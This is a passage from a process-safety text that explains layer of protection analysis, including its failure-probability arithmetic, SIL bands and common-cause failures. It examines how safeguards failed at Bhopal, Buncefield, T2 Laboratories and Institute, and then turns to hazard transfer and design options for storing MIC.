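Bridges and colleagues call independence the most important rule. It applies to people as well as equipment, so an analyst should not count the same shift of operators twice in one accident sequence. A protective layer must also be independent of whatever started the sequence. If the cooling failed because the control system failed, an alarm that runs on the same control system may fail too, so the simplest course is to give the alarm no credit.

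The third test requires inspections, trials and records. Most companies that Bridges and colleagues deal with accept this for equipment but have no programme for testing how their operators respond to critical alarms. Under the method's rules, a company cannot claim the 0.1 for an operator whose response nobody has tested.

Suppose the reactor's alarm, trip and relief valve all pass. The analyst multiplies the starting frequency by the PFD of each layer:

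*f* = *f*₀ × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × PFD₃

| | Value | Frequency after this step |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling fails | 0.1 a year | Once in 10 years |
| Operator fails to stop the feed | 0.1 | Once in 100 years |
| Trip fails | 0.01 | Once in 10,000 years |
| Relief valve fails | 0.01 | Once in 1,000,000 years |

The answer is one in a million per year. Every factor is a power of ten, so the analyst can multiply them by counting zeros (1 + 1 + 2 + 2 = 6), and Bridges and colleagues are scornful of companies that buy software for it. If other faults could burst the reactor, such as a feed valve that sticks open, the analyst works out a frequency for each and adds them up.

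Finally, the analyst compares the result with a frequency that the company or regulator will tolerate. The fuel storage guidance has a scale for single accident scenarios, which depends on how many people the accident could kill:

| Deaths | Tolerable if the company has done all that is reasonably practicable | Broadly acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 per year | Below 1 in 100,000 |
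| 2–10 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 | Below 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 11–50 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000,000 | Below 1 in 10,000,000 |

If the burst could kill five people, the reactor is right on the line between the two columns.

### How reliable the trip must be

Analysts often specify a trip by working backwards from a target accident frequency. Without its trip, the reactor would burst once in 10,000 years (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01). To reduce that to once in a million years, the company needs a trip with a PFD of 0.01 or lower. IEC 61511 sorts trips into four safety integrity levels (SILs) according to their average PFD.

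| Level | PFD | Reduction in accident frequency |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

A value on a boundary belongs to the lower level, so a trip at exactly 0.01 is the best possible SIL 1. A company that wants some margin would order SIL 2. Process companies generally avoid SIL 4. The second edition of the standard dropped its special requirements for that level, and Primatech attributes the change to a common view that SIL 4 is too hard to achieve and maintain.

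The bands apply to trips that the plant needs at most about once a year. When a layer has to act often, multiplying the number of demands per year by the PFD gives the wrong answer. Bridges and colleagues consider a device with a PFD of 0.01 that technicians test once a year and that has to act ten times a year. Multiplying 10 by 0.01 gives one accident every ten years. But the device breaks down only 0.02 times a year, and an accident can't happen until it does, so the true figure is one every 50 years. In these cases the analyst should treat the breakdown of the device, rather than the original cause, as the starting event.

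A control system that does not meet IEC 61511 gets much less credit than a trip, and a company may claim at most a tenfold reduction in accident frequency from it. The standard's second edition allows at most one protective layer to run through such a system if the system itself caused the initial fault, and two if it did not. Each layer still has to be separate enough to fail on its own.

A SIL rating reflects the reliability of the instruments more than how well people maintain them. Designers who follow the standard add up the failure rates of the sensor, the logic and the valve. Bridges and colleagues object that this omits human errors, such as a technician leaving the trip switched off after a test or miscalibrating all its sensors in the same way. They say such errors can reduce a system rated SIL 3 to SIL 1 in practice.

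### When layers share a part

Suppose the company saves money by wiring the alarm and the trip to the same temperature sensor. If the sensor sticks, no alarm sounds and the trip does nothing. Under the simplest rule in the fuel storage guidance, a safeguard that shares a component with another does not count as a separate layer. Only the trip counts, and the result is ten times worse:

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or one in 100,000 per year

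This rule is stricter than necessary, since the operator can still help when the sensor works and another part of the trip has failed. Suppose the sensor accounts for half of the trip's PFD, 0.005, and the logic and valve for the other half. Then the alarm and trip both fail if the sensor fails (0.005), or if the sensor works but the rest of the trip and the operator both fail (0.005 × 0.1 = 0.0005). The total is 0.0055. The simple rule gives 0.01, which is a little under twice as high, while treating the two as independent gives 0.001, which is more than five times too low. The guidance lets a company use 0.0055 instead of 0.01 if it carries out the more detailed analysis.

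Protective layers can also share an entire control system. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), investigated a gasoline spill from a vapour recovery unit, which captures the fumes that escape when tankers load. HSE's *Overfill of vapour recovery units* (2023) reports that the unit's overfill protection ran on its control system. When that system failed, it held the inlet and outlet valves open, and liquid flowed through the unit and out of the air stack. The overheating protection and emergency shutdown relied on the same system, so one failure could disable at least three safety functions.

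HSE's laboratory had found the same weakness in analyses as well as in equipment. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined 15 studies that operators of fuel storage sites had sent to the regulator. Many failed to show that their layers were independent, and the same level gauge or controller often seemed to serve more than one layer. One company counted the failure of its tank gauge as a cause of overfilling and then claimed credit for an alarm that depended on that gauge.

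### Hidden failures and the test interval

A trip's probability of failure on demand (PFD) comes largely from unnoticed faults. A shut-off valve that stands open for years can seize, and it looks the same as a working valve until someone tries to close it. Engineers call this a dangerous undetected failure.

Say that such failures occur at a steady rate λ, and that technicians test the device every *T* years and repair whatever they find. Just after a test, the chance that the device has failed is zero. After a time *t* it is about λ*t*, as long as that number is small. Just before the next test it reaches λ*T*. The plant may need the device at any moment in between, so what matters is the average:

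PFD ≈ λ*T* / 2

A device with a failure rate of 0.02 a year has a PFD of 0.01 if it is tested every year and 0.05 if it is tested every five years. (Without the approximation, the five-year figure is 0.048.) Testing every five years therefore gives a fifth of the protection that yearly testing does. The formula assumes that each test finds every fault and leaves the device as good as new, so real devices usually do somewhat worse.

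Testing can also introduce faults. To remove a relief valve for inspection, technicians often close block valves on either side of it, and somebody has to reopen them afterward. Several companies shared their own figures with a committee writing a guidebook on protection layers. Their relief valves had PFDs between 0.001 and 0.02, while the chance that a block valve was shut when its tag showed it sealed open was between 0.01 and 0.04. The committee therefore set the PFD of any relief valve with ordinary block valves at 0.1 until the site can prove by independent audit that it leaves them closed less than once in 200 times. A company can also prevent this mistake by installing, for example, two relief valves with a switching valve that always leaves a path open to one of them.

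#### Why a second device helps less than it should

A company can lower the probability of failure on demand (PFD) by installing two devices, either of which can do the job alone. If each fails one time in a hundred and their failures are independent, both fail one time in ten thousand. But real devices have common-cause failures, in which a single event disables more than one of them. The same dirt can block two sensors, and a technician who misreads a calibration sheet will probably misread it for both.

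Suppose that 10% of each device's failures are of this kind. The chance that a common cause has disabled both is

0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001

The other 90% of failures are independent, and they coincide with probability

0.009 × 0.009 ≈ 0.00008

The total is about 0.0011, roughly ten times worse than 0.0001, and nearly all of it comes from the common causes. A third identical device would bring the total down only to about 0.0010, because the dirt or the technician would disable that one too. To do better, the company has to make the devices less alike, for example by buying different types and having different people test them.

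If technicians test both devices on the same day, even the figure for independent failures is slightly too low. Both devices are then least reliable at the same time, just before the next test, so the average chance of a double failure is 0.00013 instead of 0.0001.

Some companies leave common causes of failure out of their calculations. Bridges and colleagues report that one of them has seen organisations describe a single trip with two sensors, one logic unit and two valves as two trips with one sensor and one valve each. Multiplying the PFDs of the two supposed trips gives a lower PFD, but the calculation ignores the shared logic unit and everything else that could disable both.

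### How much to trust the answer

The same reactor with the same three safeguards can have very different results, depending on how the company wired and maintains them.

| Assumption, each added to the one above | Burst frequency per year |
|---|---|
| Alarm, trip and relief valve are separate and well maintained | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Alarm and trip share a sensor | 1 in 100,000 |
| The relief valve has ordinary block valves | 1 in 10,000 |
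| Technicians test the trip every five years instead of every year | 1 in 2,000 |

An inspector reading a list of equipment could not distinguish the first row from the last.

Analysts can also choose their numbers badly. Chambers and colleagues, working only from the paperwork, found that companies usually gave alarms and operators a PFD of 0.1 because it appeared in a table in the standard, without evidence from the site. The estimated frequency of the events that could start an overfill ranged from about 0.0002 to 12 a year. Differences in deliveries between depots can hardly explain a factor of 50,000. Several analysts had split a starting event into components and multiplied them as though they were independent, which can give unrealistically low values. Only one of the 15 studies tested how much its conclusion depended on an assumption.

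Extra factors can also cause errors. Some companies multiply the result by the chance that a leak ignites, that someone is nearby, and that the person dies. One of the 15 studies lowered its result by a factor of about 2,500 this way. Another multiplied by 0.2 for having trained staff and by 0.5 for having a fire alarm, which made its risk look ten times smaller. Chambers and colleagues thought neither the training nor the alarm factor belonged in the calculation.

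In an eight-hour batch, a loss of cooling might cause a runaway only during two critical hours. An analyst who counts only those hours assumes that the cooling can fail only within them. If the pump stopped earlier and nobody noticed, the critical phase begins without cooling. Bridges and colleagues accept this shorter count only where operators confirm that the cooling works before each critical phase. For very dangerous reactions, some plants run a dummy batch first.

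Teams can overestimate or underestimate risk. Some assume that a vessel will burst as soon as the pressure passes the relief valve's setting, but manufacturers test vessels well above that pressure, and the vessel would probably hold to three or four times its maximum working pressure. Bridges and colleagues think that companies have tended to overestimate risk and buy trip systems they do not need. An unneeded trip system costs money and sometimes shuts the plant down when nothing is wrong, and restarting the plant carries risks too. Before Buncefield, however, most analysts would have expected nothing worse than a pool fire from an overflowing petrol tank.

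#### One in a million

The same authors think that any single factor in a LOPA may be ten times too high or too low. Unrelated errors might partly cancel, but these are likely to be in the same direction, because one maintenance department looks after the pump, the trip and the relief valve, and if it is careless with one it is probably careless with all of them.

They support this with a comparison from nuclear power. By their account, companies seeking a reactor licence had to show that the chance of a meltdown was one in a million per year, and every analysis did. They count eight meltdowns, three of them unpublished, in the roughly 9,000 reactor-years that the world's operating reactors had run, which gives an actual rate of about one in a thousand. The calculation is rough because it multiplies the number of reactors now operating by their average age, which leaves out the years that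 closed reactors ran, and because nobody can check the unpublished cases. Counting only the five published meltdowns and doubling the reactor-years would still give a rate more than 250 times the prediction.

From this, the method's own originators conclude that a calculated risk below one in 10,000 per year is "meaningless and not supportable". But most of the 15 fuel storage studies used a target of one in a million, and the guidance's scale of acceptable frequencies continues well below that. If they are right, nobody can show that the reactor in the worked example meets its target, even in the best case.

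The target is still useful if companies treat it as a specification. To meet a target of one in a million, the designer of this reactor must find layers that pass the tests and together reduce the starting frequency by a factor of 100,000. Applying the same rule to every reactor matters more than whether the result really is one in a million. Bridges and colleagues similarly advise distrusting the numbers but trusting the comparison between options. The comparison is more reliable because both options share many of the same errors. For example, if the cooling really fails once a year instead of once in ten years, the value of a separate alarm sensor relative to a more frequent test stays the same.

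LOPA is also quick. Its originators say that it can replace nearly all of the full quantitative risk studies a company might need, in a tenth of the time. It stops people from counting a training course or a duplicate alarm as protection. However, it can assess only accidents that somebody has already thought of. The originators expected companies to use it on one to five per cent of the scenarios that a hazard study finds. Some companies now require it for all of them, often in the same meetings as the hazard study, and the originators complain that this takes time from the search for scenarios nobody has noticed.

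### How inherent changes enter the sum

An inherent change can lower the starting frequency. If designers lay out the reactor so that coolant circulates without a pump, as in the plant Kletz described, the cooling might fail once in 100 years instead of once in ten. The calculated burst frequency then falls tenfold, as it would if the company added another operator response.

A smaller inventory usually reduces an accident's consequence but not its frequency. On the fuel storage guidance's scale, an accident that could kill between 11 and 50 people is broadly acceptable below a frequency of one in ten million per year, while the threshold for an accident that could kill only one person is one in 100,000 per year. Making a reactor small enough to move from the first category to the second therefore reduces the protection needed by a factor of 100, which is as much as a good relief valve provides.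 If the designers find a reaction that cannot build up enough pressure to burst the vessel, they don't need to calculate the protection for that accident because it cannot happen.

A tenfold reduction in risk counts the same in the calculation whether it comes from an added layer or an inherent change, which undervalues the inherent change. A trip keeps its PFD of 0.01 only while technicians test it each year, but a small reactor needs no testing to stay small. When a company calculates that a trip and a smaller vessel reduce risk equally, the estimate for the vessel is usually more likely to still be accurate in ten years.

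A trip or relief valve also protects only against the causes it can detect. An analyst could fairly have given the safety valves at Flixborough credit against excess pressure, but the temporary pipe failed before the pressure was high enough to open them. A smaller inventory reduces the damage even from a failure that nobody anticipated.

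## How protective layers fail in a working plant

Layer of protection analysis did not exist in 1980, but an analyst using it at the Bhopal pesticide factory in central India would have found many layers to count. The tanks of toxic liquid had refrigeration, a temperature alarm, an empty spare tank, a scrubber to neutralise escaping gas, a flare to burn it and water sprays to knock it down. On the night of 2–3 December 1984, a reaction in one tank sent a cloud of gas over the city, and none of these systems stopped it.

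### What was in the tank, and why

Union Carbide India Limited, a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, ran the factory and made the insecticide carbaryl there under the name Sevin. It began in 1969 by mixing imported ingredients, and from 1980 it made its own. One of them was methyl isocyanate (MIC), a liquid that boils at 39°C and gives off a vapour heavier than air that attacks the eyes and lungs. The factory made MIC from phosgene and monomethylamine:

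COCl₂ + CH₃NH₂ → CH₃NCO + 2 HCl

The plant then reacted the MIC with alpha-naphthol to make carbaryl. Farmers bought only the carbaryl. The plant stored MIC between the two stages because the process ran partly in batches and the stages operated on different schedules. According to JPT's *Bhopal Root Cause Analysis*, the design called for keeping that stock to a minimum.

Three underground steel tanks of 57 cubic metres each held the MIC. On the night of the accident tank 610 contained about 41 tonnes and tank 611 about 15, while the third was empty. The pesticide unit took at most three tonnes a day, so tank 610 alone held two weeks' supply. Fiona Macleod, a process safety engineer, writes in Loss Prevention Bulletin's *Remembering Bhopal* (2014) that the designers meant the tank to be less than half full and that it was over 80% full. (Union Carbide put it at 70%.)

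The stock was still there because the factory was failing. By 1984 it was running at a quarter of its capacity, and the company had decided to close it for good by 31 December. Operators made the last batch of MIC between 18 and 22 October. They ran the final distillation too hot, which left 12–16% chloroform in the product against a limit of 0.5%, and they sent it to tank 610 when it should have gone to the spare. The company planned to turn all the MIC into pesticide before the closure, but Indira Gandhi's assassination on 31 October led to unrest and a curfew, which held up work until the end of November. On 30 November and 1 December operators tried to push the liquid out with nitrogen, but the tank would not hold pressure.

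On the evening of 2 December water got into tank 610. Loss Prevention Bulletin's *Bhopal* (1985), a summary of Union Carbide's investigation, puts the amount at 450 to 900 kg. Water and MIC react to give methylamine, carbon dioxide and a lot of heat. That much water could react directly with only a fraction of the MIC, but the heat started a second reaction. In Union Carbide's account, hot chloroform broke down into chloride, which corroded the stainless steel, and the iron this released made the remaining MIC react with itself. About half of the residue left in the tank was a solid made of MIC molecules joined in threes. The temperature must have passed 200°C, and the investigators calculated an average pressure of 13.4 bar in a tank designed for 3.8. Macleod and Richard Shone, in Loss Prevention Bulletin's *Remembering Bhopal 40 years on* (2024), think the iron more probably came in with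 the water, from rusty pipes.

One estimate is that 28 to 30 tonnes escaped over about two hours. Other estimates exceed 40 tonnes, which would be nearly everything in the tank, although 12.5 tonnes of residue stayed behind.

### The safeguards, one at a time

The refrigeration unit was meant to keep the liquid MIC near 0°C, where it reacts slowly. Managers shut the unit down in June 1984, and according to Broughton (2005), in *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath*, staff drained its coolant for use elsewhere in the plant. The MIC then stayed at 15–20°C, whereas Union Carbide's sister plant in West Virginia kept it at or below 5°C. It is unclear whether the unit could have removed the heat once hundreds of kilograms of water were in the tank. Macleod suggests that refrigeration, together with reliable temperature gauges, might have given the operators time to prevent the release.

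The temperature alarm was set for a cold tank, but the tank had warmed up. By Union Carbide's account, staff disconnected the alarm and never reset it to a higher temperature. Macleod writes that it was in a permanent state of alarm. Either way, it could not have warned anyone in the control room. If it had worked as designed, it should have sounded when the first small amount of water went in.

The pressure gauge did work. It read 1.1 bar at 10.20 p.m. and 1.7 bar at 11 p.m., a quarter of an hour after a change of shift. The new operator, who may not have known the earlier reading, took this as normal, and it was within the usual range of 1.1 to 2.7. An alarm for rapid changes would have caught the rise, but the tanks had no high-pressure alarm of any kind. By 12.15 a.m. the reading was 3.1 bar, and it soon went off the scale. The supervisor ran outside and felt heat coming from the tank.

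Operators could in principle have run some of the liquid into the empty spare tank, leaving less to escape. But the transfer pumps were out of use, and by the time anyone understood what was happening, the reaction was already violent. The spare tank would have been more useful in October, when the operators were supposed to put the contaminated batch there. If they had, tank 610 would have held less liquid and less chloroform.

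The relief valve opened as it should, and the tank did not burst. But the valve protects only the vessel, and the gas it released went on to the scrubber, an 18-metre column in which caustic soda solution runs down over packing and neutralises the rising gas. The scrubber's pump had been on standby since MIC production stopped on 23 October, and the supervisor started it by hand after midnight. The flow meter showed no flow, but the caustic was warm the next morning, so some of the gas had probably reacted. The scrubber normally cleaned small routine vents, and Macleod thinks this release would quickly have overloaded it even in full operation.

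The flare mainly burned waste gas from other parts of the plant, but could also burn gas that the scrubber missed. Maintenance workers had removed a corroded length of pipe between the scrubber and the flare and not replaced it. In 2014 Macleod thought a lit flare could have greatly reduced the harm or possibly prevented it. Ten years later she wrote that nobody will ever know whether it would have coped.

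The designers intended the water sprays for leaks near the ground, such as a failed pump seal, but the gas was coming out of the top of the scrubber, 30 metres up. Union Carbide's investigators blamed low water pressure, because the jets fell short on the night but reached the top of the scrubber in a later test. According to IChemE's *Lessons Learned Database*, however, the sprays could only knock down low clouds.

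There were almost no protective layers outside the plant fence. Staff sounded the public siren and then silenced it, and the town had no emergency plan. Macleod believes many people might have survived if they had known to cover their mouth and nose with a wet cloth and to stay indoors or run across the wind.

The factory's refrigeration and temperature alarm would have acted while the reaction was small, and had a fair chance of success if they were in working order. The scrubber, flare and sprays had to deal with the full release, and at least two of the three were probably too small or too low for it even when new.

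Estimates of the Bhopal death toll differ several-fold, largely because they cover different periods. *Bhopal, Dunsmuir and TRPA1* (Shusterman and Salmon, 2025) cites about 2,500 deaths in the first three days, and state government figures of 3,598 by November 1989 and more than 6,000 by 1994. Broughton gives at least 3,800 immediate deaths and notes estimates as high as 10,000 for the first few days. In 2006 the Indian government told its Supreme Court that the gas had killed 15,248 people and injured 554,895. *Keeping Bhopal Relevant for the Next Generation of Engineers* (Petruzzelli, 2024) puts the long-term toll at 20,000 or more. Many people fled the city immediately and never returned, so later health studies missed them.

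### How the water got in

Nobody has settled this. The two official investigating teams worked for interested parties, and in December 1985 the state government dissolved a judge's inquiry before it published anything.

India's Council of Scientific and Industrial Research concluded that workers washing out filter pipes more than 100 metres away had let water run back through a shared vent line. Nobody had first sealed off the tanks by bolting in a metal plate, called a slip blind, as was normal practice. Critics reply that the water had too little pressure to climb seven metres and that closed valves were in its way. Two months later, investigators drilled into the line's lowest point and found it dry.

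Union Carbide's consultants concluded that a disgruntled worker had connected a hose to the tank on purpose. Their evidence was a missing pressure gauge, a hose left running and altered log sheets. Everyone on the shift disputes this. The theory also suited the company's defence that no safety system can protect against deliberate acts.

Macleod's 2014 article lists two more possibilities. Water and other contaminants may have seeped in over six weeks, or somebody may have connected a water hose instead of a nitrogen hose. To the objection that the water and nitrogen pipes had different colours and nozzles, she answered that about 150,000 British drivers a year put the wrong fuel in their cars.

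She now prefers the explanation of Kenneth Bloch, a reliability engineer, which accounts for the tank's failure to hold pressure. In his reconstruction, the vent valve on top of tank 610 had clogged and could not close. Operators tried to wash it clean to get the MIC out, relying on a single closed valve between the hose and the tank. That valve felt shut because solid deposits were plugging it, and the water dissolved them. This is an inference from the state of the equipment, not an eyewitness account, but it explains the events without a saboteur and gives the workers a sensible reason for what they did.

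It also explains why anyone was using water near a chemical that reacts violently with it. Bloch and Vaughen (2024), in *The Bhopal Gas Tragedy*, trace this through several earlier decisions, each of which seemed reasonable:

1. Union Carbide's standard called for stainless steel wherever MIC might go, since rust turns MIC into a solid that clogs pipes. To save money, engineers at Bhopal built the vent lines from ordinary steel. They could justify it because nitrogen flowed through the lines constantly and kept out moist air.
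2. The pumps that moved MIC to the pesticide unit leaked. One failed seal in February 1982 put 16 people in hospital. Operators stopped using the pumps and pushed the liquid out with nitrogen pressure.
3. To build up that pressure they had to close the vent valve, which cut off the nitrogen flow protecting the vent lines. The lines rusted and began to clog.
4. Staff cleared the clogs by washing the lines with water, and this became routine.

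The second step made the plant safer for the people who worked beside the pumps, but it also removed the condition that had made the first step acceptable, and nobody rechecked the first step.

### Why the layers failed together

The alarm, the scrubber and the flare, with a tenfold credit for each, would together have cut the calculated frequency of a disaster by a factor of a thousand. Because all three were out of service, they did not reduce it.

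The three layers had no parts in common, so anyone checking for shared equipment would have judged them independent, but they all depended on the same budget. Macleod describes a series of savings at the loss-making factory that ended in a 1983 programme of deep cuts to staff, maintenance and training. The company turned off the refrigeration to save money, left the missing section of flare pipe out, and removed the night shift's maintenance crew. Random breakdowns rarely coincide, but a company that is short of money tends to cut spending everywhere at once, and safety equipment is easy to cut because the plant can keep producing without it.

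A second shared cause was the belief that the danger ended when production stopped. The scrubber went to standby when the MIC unit shut down, and staff had stopped mixing the tank's contents a few days before. According to the 1985 summary of Union Carbide's report, many of the safeguards went out of service without anyone recognising that a hazard remained.

The refrigeration unit also depended on other hardware, since it could cool the tank only while a pump circulated the liquid through it (Bloch, 2017). The Bhopal Medical Appeal (2019), which campaigns for the survivors, calculates that the failure of this one pump would have disabled seven safeguards.

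Union Carbide's investigators blamed the gradual decay of well-designed safety measures, while Macleod traces the causes to the design itself. The evidence supports some of each, so better maintenance alone would not have been enough. It could not have given the tanks a high-pressure alarm or made the water sprays reach 30 metres.

Kletz drew a different lesson, pointing out that MIC was an intermediate that was convenient but not essential to store. Union Carbide had designed a plant whose batches could not run without a buffer of stored MIC, but the product did not require that design. *The export of hazardous industries in 2015* (Castleman, 2016) reports that large German and Japanese companies would not keep MIC in large tanks. According to the National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012), a plant in Texas makes MIC and uses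 it up moments later. At Bhopal, staff converted all the remaining MIC into carbaryl by 22 December, less than three weeks after the disaster. India's scientific council criticised the "needless storage" of so much MIC for so long. If the tank had held only one day's supply, at most three tonnes could have escaped, whether or not the scrubber worked.

### A missing padlock and a vent that was too small

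Layers can also fail in profitable plants. In the early hours of 11 December 2005, staff at the Buncefield fuel depot north of London were filling a tank with petrol. The tank had a level gauge, which supplied the control room display and its alarms, and a separate switch that should have shut off the flow if the petrol rose too high. According to the British regulators' account, *Buncefield: Why did it happen?* (2011), the gauge stuck, so the display showed a steady level and no alarm sounded as the tank kept filling. The switch also failed, because it needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position and nobody had fitted one. The supplier had not made clear to the installer or the site what the padlock was for. Petrol overflowed and formed a cloud, which exploded. The explosion, on a Sunday morning, injured more than 40 people but killed nobody.

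An analyst could reasonably have counted the gauge and the switch as two layers, because they had different parts and failed for different reasons. But the gauge had stuck 14 times since staff serviced the tank that August, so the depot depended on the switch far more than anyone had planned. The switch had the kind of hidden fault that inspections are meant to find, but here the weakness was the inspection lever itself.

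T2 Laboratories, a small company in Jacksonville, Florida, made a petrol additive in a 2,450-gallon reactor. On 19 December 2007 the cooling failed, much as in the previous section's worked example, and the reaction ran away. The reactor had a rupture disk, a thin plate that bursts at a set pressure to let the contents out. The disk burst too late to relieve the pressure, and the reactor blew apart. According to AIChE's *T2 Laboratories, Reactive Hazard Recognition*, the explosion killed four people, including one of the owners, and injured 32, most of them members of the public at neighbouring businesses. Debris landed up to a mile away.

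The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, found that an inadequate cooling system was the probable cause of the T2 explosion (CSB, 2009). It also faulted the relief system, which worked but could not contain the reaction. A vent protects the vessel only if it releases gas as fast as the reaction makes it. Because a runaway reaction keeps speeding up, an engineer has to know how fast it could go in the worst case to size the vent. T2's owners were a chemical engineer and a chemist, but Word (2009) reported that neither had training in reactive chemicals or knew that a runaway could happen, and maintenance would not have corrected that lack of knowledge.

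Attackers have also interfered with plant safety systems, so a layer may need protection against sabotage as well as neglect.

### The shield at Institute

Union Carbide's sister plant in Institute, West Virginia, still made and stored MIC in 2008, when Bayer CropScience owned it. On 28 August, a runaway reaction burst a tank of pesticide waste there, killing two workers and throwing the 5,000-pound vessel up to 50 feet through pipes and equipment. The explosion was within 80 feet of a tank holding more than 13,000 pounds (about six tonnes) of MIC, according to ISHN's *Did Institute, W. Va. narrowly escape a Bhopal-type catastrophe*.

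The safeguards on the waste tank had failed in familiar ways. Bayer had bypassed safety devices and departed from its written start-up procedure, as Claims Journal (2011) reported, and equipment faults kept distracting the operators. But a heavy mesh of steel rope surrounded the MIC tank. Debris hit the mesh, and the tank was undamaged. (The Center for Public Integrity's *Multiple safety failures identified in chemical explosion* has metal shards reaching the tank itself. The National Research Council, which studied the plant at the CSB's request, has them hitting the shield.)

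This is the best case on record for added protection. The shield was passive, so the bypassed devices and the distracted crew could not affect it. Nobody could save money by turning it off, so it was independent in a way that the layers at Bhopal only appeared to be.

The CSB calculated that the shield would have stopped the flying vessel in a direct hit on the tank, but its investigators worried that a strike near the top of the frame could have shifted the frame into an MIC pipe and released the gas. Debris could also have hit the tank's vent pipe. The shield protected the tank but left its connections exposed, and it would have done nothing to stop water getting into the tank, which was how the Bhopal disaster started. Bayer seems to have recognised these limits. After the explosion it halted MIC production while it cut the amount it kept on the site and built underground storage, and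 its archives already held studies of how to do without the stored MIC altogether.

### Signs that layers are decaying

Most of what went wrong at Bhopal was visible for months to anyone walking round with the design documents.

An auditor can start with instruments that the staff no longer trust. The temperature gauge on the MIC tanks went up only to 25°C, and according to the Bhopal Medical Appeal its needle was often past the end of the scale when the circulation pump failed. Other examples are alarms that are always on, alarms that somebody has disconnected for that reason, and gauges like the one at Buncefield, which staff sometimes freed by hand when it stuck, without logging the fault.

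The next thing to ask for is a list of out-of-service safeguards, with the date each one stopped, the date it is due back and what is replacing it until then. Union Carbide's investigators could not establish when work on the Bhopal flare had begun.

Operators also follow routines that appear nowhere in the design, such as washing the vent lines with water. They do not usually hide these routines, because to them this is simply how the plant runs. Bloch advises asking them how they operate the process, and whether it responds only when they depart from the instructions. A good answer often leads to equipment that nobody has repaired.

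A written procedure can look complete and still offer no protection if staff cannot follow it, or can follow it only by putting themselves in danger. At Bhopal, the rule for washing pipes required maintenance workers to insert a slip blind first, but by December 1984 the night shift had no maintenance workers. The work was also dangerous. In 1981, a man died after removing a slip blind, when liquid sprayed out through valves that should have been shut. Written procedures should therefore be checked against the night shift's rota.

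Records can mislead too. Macleod cites a former operator's account that the plant used its own dispensary to treat people hurt by leaks and usually logged the incidents as lost material. Comparing the dispensary's records with the incident log would have quickly revealed the discrepancy. In May 1982 a Union Carbide audit found that toxic material could escape from the MIC unit and storage area through equipment failure or maintenance problems. A year later the Indian subsidiary's action plan described the deficiencies as "either corrected or in the process of being corrected". Auditors should check claims like that by inspecting the equipment. In the same period the company dismissed three union leaders after protests about safety, which must have discouraged others from speaking up.

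To check whether the layers are independent, the auditor can list what each one needs to work, including the pump, the power supply, the contractor and the line in the budget, and look for repeated entries. The drawings show shared parts but not shared budgets, for which the warning sign is a plant that is losing money, shedding experienced staff or approaching closure.

The last check is to compare the amount of hazardous material on site with the safeguards still running, and it matters most when a plant is idle. In November 1984 the MIC unit at Bhopal was shut down, so the scrubber and refrigeration were off too, but the tanks still held about 56 tonnes of MIC.

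## Comparing designs and checking whether the danger has moved

A designer who has removed or reduced a hazard still has to check whether the new design brings a different danger or moves the old one to other people or places. Engineers call this hazard transfer. In its study of the pesticide plant at Institute, West Virginia, the National Research Council quotes a definition of inherently safer technology that the Center for Chemical Process Safety wrote for the US Department of Homeland Security in 2010. Under that definition, the engineer must state what the hazard is, where it is, whom it could harm and which other technology is the comparison.

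### Safer with respect to what?

Household refrigerators in the 1920s used ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride as the cooling fluid. All three are toxic, two can burn, and leaks killed people in their homes. In 1928 Thomas Midgley's team, working for General Motors, found that a chlorofluorocarbon (CFC) cooled well, did not burn and was barely toxic. Midgley demonstrated the last two properties to the American Chemical Society in 1930 by inhaling the gas and blowing out a candle with it. CFCs largely ended the fires and poisonings.

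CFCs also damaged the ozone layer. They are so stable that they drift unchanged into the upper atmosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine, which destroys ozone. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted this in 1974, and in 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning every spring. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase CFCs out. A purer or better-made CFC would not have avoided the problem, because the stability that made the gas harmless in a kitchen also let it reach the stratosphere.

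The first replacements contained no chlorine but were strong greenhouse gases. Many new household refrigerators now use isobutane, so manufacturers have gone back to a flammable fluid. They make it acceptable by using very little, typically less than 150 grams per refrigerator.

Other transfers of danger are easier to foresee. Above 31°C and about 74 times atmospheric pressure, carbon dioxide becomes a "supercritical" fluid, which is nearly as dense as a liquid but spreads like a gas and dissolves oils well. Food companies use it to extract flavourings from hops in place of solvents such as hexane, which is about as flammable as petrol. The switch removes the fire hazard, but the vessels run at 100 atmospheres or more, and a burst would release a lot of stored energy and a gas that can suffocate people. A company that already runs high-pressure equipment well might reasonably switch, while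 a small firm without that experience might be safer with the solvent.

A hazard can also move to different people. A plant that cuts its storage may have to switch from railcars to trucks, which carry roughly a tenth as much, according to the National Research Council. The trucks then pass through towns whose fire crews may never have dealt with the chemical, whereas the plant's own staff know it well and have leak detectors. The total risk could rise even as the risk to the plant's neighbours falls.

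### Four options at Institute

The Institute plant made and stored MIC, as the Bhopal factory had. After the 2008 explosion there, the CSB asked the National Research Council whether the plant could have made its pesticides with less MIC or none. Hendershot sat on the council's committee, which reported in 2012.

The stock of MIC had once reached a million pounds. By 2008 it was at most 200,000 pounds (about 91 tonnes), still more than twice what the Bhopal tank held. The National Research Council reports that a previous owner, Rhône-Poulenc, presented its worst-case scenario to the public in 1994. In that scenario, a release of 253,600 pounds could threaten lives up to nine miles away, which is the distance from the site to Charleston, the state capital.

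As at Bhopal, the stock existed because parts of the plant ran on different schedules. The MIC unit ran best without stopping for most of the year. Farmers needed some of the pesticides only in season, and the reactor that made one of them, carbaryl, shut down for three days in every fifteen so staff could clear out solids. A full stock covered about ten days of normal production.

The committee compared four options.

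| Option | Main gains | Main losses |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the existing process | Very pure MIC (99.9%), less wastewater, no new plant to build | Up to 200,000 pounds of MIC in storage |
| Make the pesticides without MIC | No MIC to leak | Less pure product, more waste, more toxic dust |
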